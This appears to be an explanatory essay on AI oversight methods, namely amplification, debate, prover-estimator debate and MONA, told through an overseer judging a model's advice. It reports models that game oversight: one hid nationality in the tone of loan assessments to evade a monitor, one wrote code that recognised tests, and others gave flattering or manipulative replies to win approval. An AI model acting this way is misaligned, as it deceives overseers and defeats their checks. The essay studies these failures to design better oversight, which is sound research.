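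Training can have a similar effect on a modern AI system, even though the system doesn't usually list millions of replies before giving one. Suppose Arthur makes 100 mistakes of a kind that Hugh catches 90% of the time, and 100 of a kind that he catches 10% of the time. If training removes exactly the mistakes Hugh catches, 100 remain, and 90 of them are of the kind he usually misses. Arthur now makes half as many mistakes, but Hugh catches a much smaller share of them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives this as one reason to expect undetected errors if AI agents take over alignment research, which is difficult to supervise in much the same way.

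Hugh's helpers don't automatically solve this problem. If he asks another instance whether a reply is a trick, that instance also searches for the answer with the highest rating. Its answer is trustworthy if the new question is easier for Hugh to judge than the original, because the search is then less likely to find an answer that fools him. The hope is that Hugh can judge the smallest questions reliably, and that honest advice at each level makes him reliable at the next. If he can be fooled at one level, he can no longer count on honest advice at the levels above it.

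In his other reply, Christiano proposed that approval should also guide Arthur's internal steps, including its search. A critic in the same discussion couldn't see how this avoided Hugh's errors instead of moving them to those steps. The critic has a point, since Hugh could misjudge a step in the search just as he could misjudge one of Arthur's replies. But small, ordinary steps should offer fewer opportunities for a strange mistake than the best of ten million finished replies. The proposal therefore reduces the danger if Arthur's designers can build such an agent, which is hard when training alone shapes how Arthur searches.

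### Replies that make themselves right

Every consulted instance comes from the same model, which creates another way for bad advice to be rewarded. The contributor who warned that trees of people might drift into attractors also worried that linked copies could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

In one version of the scheme, helpers predict what Hugh would write. Suppose that when his helpers are careful, Hugh writes careful but varied answers, and the model predicts them correctly only 40% of the time. When the helpers sound alarmed, he nearly always writes "Sign nothing", and the model is right 99% of the time. Training that rewards overall accuracy then favours alarmed advice. A single prediction that has no effect on Hugh can't make his answers easier to predict, but the same model also writes the advice he reads before he answers.

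In the approval version, the outcome depends on which ratings count. Suppose an honest reply about the flour mill's contract gets 0.9 and leads Hugh to rate the contract 0.3, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and leads him to rate it 0.7. If training uses the sum of the two ratings, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. If training uses only the reply's own rating, the honest reply scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6.

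Christiano's definition uses the second arrangement, since each instance cares only about the rating of its own reply. But engineers could easily undo it. If they trained several versions of Arthur and kept the one whose proposals got the highest ratings overall, they might select the flatterer.

The contributor suggested that removing such links could require expensive training on clean examples in which people did much of the work. This limits how much the model can gain by influencing its own examples, but it also gives up some of the savings that made consultation attractive.

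### Setting two copies against each other

Hugh might judge a reply better if another agent argued against the instance that wrote it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to show the judge what is wrong with the other's case.

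In the bakery, one instance of Arthur might argue for signing the contract. Its opponent would reply that the notice period ends a month before the mill has to announce its price. The first instance might say that the mill promised in a letter to announce the price in September, and the opponent might reply that the letter applied only to last year. Hugh can then settle the dispute by checking the date on the letter.

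This changes the reason to be honest. An instance that knows about a stolen slogan gains nothing from admitting the theft, but its opponent gains a great deal from exposing it and, as another copy of Arthur, often knows enough to do so. Irving and colleagues hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They thought this should be tested by experiment, because it may be true for some subjects and judges but not for others.

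Debate also saves Hugh most of the reading, because it follows only one path down the tree of consultations, which the agents choose. If both play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because an agent that could have won by taking another path would have taken it. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a game, without understanding their moves.

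The paper made this precise with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It replaced the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The result concerns what H could decide with help from debaters who have unlimited computing power and always play perfectly.

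| Form of help | Condition for the answer "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question | P |
| One agent gives a reply x | Some x makes H accept | NP |
| An opponent answers with y | Some x makes H accept whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| Debaters alternate for polynomially many turns | A first debater can always force H to accept | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. By the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect debate gives the right answer. This covers recursion through an exponentially large tree if the tree's depth is polynomial. The tree of consultations is such a tree if Hugh limits its depth.

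One of their examples shows how a short debate can check a huge calculation. Alice states how many of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) are prime, and how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half. Bob says which, Alice splits that half again, and after 40 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, then check whether that number is prime.

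Irving and colleagues called these results analogies, since no trained system will play perfectly at every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which debaters tried to sway an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them, so the classifier always received real evidence about the digit. Without such evidence, debate can't settle a factual question, such as whether an unseen coin landed heads.

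### When neither debater can find the mistake

An agent that knows an argument is wrong may still be unable to show where the error is. Beth Barnes identified this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments with debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem using a number that is the product of two very large primes.

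A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which one, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he chooses into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again. If only one range contains a factor at each stage, Bob catches her after six rounds in about one debate in a million.

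A dishonest instance of Arthur might use the same method on a contract with 3,000 clauses by claiming that each clause is harmless and leaving its opponent to find the exception.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the roles so that the second agent doesn't have to find the false claim. Their *prover* still breaks the main claim into parts. The *estimator* gives probabilities for the parts and can also express how they depend on one another. For Alice's ten ranges, it can report that exactly one of her claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It is then certain that her number isn't prime, even though it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true.

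The prover, Alice, must now choose a part and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off the probability was, and she loses if she gets the direction wrong. If she picks a range at random, her claim about it is probably true, and the estimator is off by only 0.1. She can break up that claim in the same way, but the next error is at most 0.01. In the final round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. Under these rules, Alice can't gain much from a flaw she can't find herself.

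But an estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. If a sound proof has ten steps, the estimator can insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. Each step then looks 90% likely to be correct, and the prover gains little by defending any one of them. The method therefore needs arguments in which small doubts about the parts can't combine to overturn the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments ρ-stable. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. For a proof whose ten steps all have to be right, ρ is 10. If a drug is judged by what most studies found, and two-thirds found that it works, the majority is lost only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

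A small ρ makes training practical. With six rounds, it takes roughly ρ⁶ debates before the training signal becomes useful. That is 4,096 debates for ρ = 4, compared with a million for guessing among ten parts. The ten-step proof has a ρ of 10, so there is no gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims of this kind and keeping debate for messier evidence.

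Their main theorem assumes that the prover can find a stable way to split the problem and answer all the resulting parts correctly, at least on most questions. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. If these conditions hold closely enough, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε measures how closely they hold. The final human judgments must also be right. If Hugh thinks October has 30 days, he can still award the debate to the wrong side.

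If no stable argument is available, the method rejects some true claims but an honest estimator can still hold its own, on average, against a dishonest prover. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover as long as each claim has few parts. The bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. (The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.)

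The July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem. It now defines stability using the overall probability that each part is wrong, instead of conditional probabilities. The authors found the mistake themselves, but it shows that a guarantee about long chains of reasoning also depends on a long chain of reasoning, which can contain errors.

Debate gives Hugh an honest critic only when the critic can use what it knows to win. Prover-estimator debate extends this to some cases where the critic knows that something is wrong but not what. Neither method helps much if both instances have learned the same false belief in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to correct a judge's systematic errors and how to prevent debaters from hiding information in the parts they propose.

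### Rewarding one step at a time

The flattering reply about the contract increased the reward only when training added its rating to the next rating. MONA, the one-step training method of Farquhar and colleagues, removes the same kind of incentive from systems that act over several steps.

Their loan task shows how well a model can cooperate with itself. The model had to remove each applicant's nationality before deciding, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

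The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than any model that ignored nationality could, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, it described a Welsh woman's finances favourably and an English woman's with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on it.

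The monitor seems to have contributed little to either result. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still produced a model that hid nationality in the tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality. Under MONA, the model didn't write a hidden message because doing so would not have increased its reward.

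In the programming task, where the model wrote tests and then code to pass them, MONA depended more on the quality of the rater. David Lindner, who worked on the paper, discussed this in a 2025 interview on Filan's podcast about AI safety research. If the rater had rewarded only correctness, trivial tests would have earned as much as thorough ones, and nothing in training would have discouraged trivial tests. Lindner thought the language model his team used as a rater also gave some credit for thoroughness, although they hadn't asked it to. They hadn't tested a rater that checked only correctness.

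He thought this imperfect rater was a reasonable model of a human overseer. The comparison is less reassuring when Hugh consults Arthur, because Arthur is good at predicting what Hugh will find odd.

A reply to Hugh is also a single step, and MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected result without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. They argue that such cheating is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps, and recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Their analysis shows that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for example by making a human rater expect a good result.

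Filan raised an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo along these lines. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and a person judges it by imagining how the book will turn out. The person may picture a bestseller and approve, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. The system then earns approval for starting a harmful plan, even though training rewarded only one step. This can happen whenever the overseer's forecast is wrong in a way that favours the plan.

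More accurate forecasts can make Hugh's ratings worse if he asks only whether a proposal will succeed. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market to estimate how useful an action will be. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden message about nationality, correctly predict a high score, and lead the overseer to reward cheating that he doesn't understand. Arthur's forecasts could have the same effect on Hugh. To prevent this, Hugh would have to ask *why* a proposal would succeed, and withhold his approval if he couldn't follow the answer.

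MONA gives up plans like AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend this trade-off for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could usually detect and fix. Their evidence is also limited to simple tasks. In the programming task, they had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. But within these tasks, the results were as expected from the argument for approval. The long-term schemes disappeared when they were no longer rewarded, and the remaining problems came from limits in what the overseer could judge.

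### Keeping approval without the recursion

The 2026 essay with the example of "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" accepts this argument for approval, but takes the view that none of the algorithms in iterated amplification would work very well, and that the systems they produced wouldn't be powerful enough to matter much to the danger from superintelligent AI.

The essay builds on a comparison that the researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that maximises the output of a program measuring success has a reason to edit the program. Designers can remove that reason by having the agent judge every plan with the current program, which gives no credit for a higher number from an edited version. Similarly, an agent that maximises the future approval of a person, Hugh, has a reason to manipulate him. If it judges plans by his present approval instead, the plan "brainwash Hugh" gets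 a low score, because Hugh doesn't currently want to be brainwashed.

This deals with plans to change Hugh later, but not with a description that misleads him while he is judging it, so the limits on Arthur's search still matter.

The essay takes two unsolved problems from Demski's discussion. The first is what happens when the judgments of a learned stand-in for Hugh diverge from his own. A capable agent needs the stand-in because it might consider billions or trillions of plans, expressed in terms no human could read, so the real Hugh can't inspect them. The second problem, which the plasma flux resonances illustrate, is that the stand-in is limited to what Hugh knows.

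Christiano had answers to both. Hugh would correct the stand-in by rating random samples of Arthur's choices, and Arthur would explain unfamiliar plans to Hugh through consultations. These answers are the parts of his proposal with the least evidence, and anyone who rejects the recursion has to replace them. The samples can miss rare failures, and the explanations are useful only if the instance giving them has reason to be honest.

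The author looks to human psychology for a replacement. Suppose Alex takes pride in being honest and admires a friend who values honesty. He would love his friend's approval, but a plan to win it by deception repels him as soon as he considers it, because he imagines what his friend would think of the plan. He may reject it even if he is sure he would never be caught. The author believes that an innate reward in the human brain produces this kind of pride, and that engineers might be able to give an AI system something similar.

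The example shows that a capable mind can sometimes use imagined approval to reject a plan for manipulating the person whose approval it wants. It doesn't show that the motive would stay strong enough in a far more intelligent system. Even people who take pride in their honesty sometimes lie. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined friend if his opinions drifted from what was good. The author doesn't claim to have solved either of Demski's problems, or to know whether this approach leads to safe AI.
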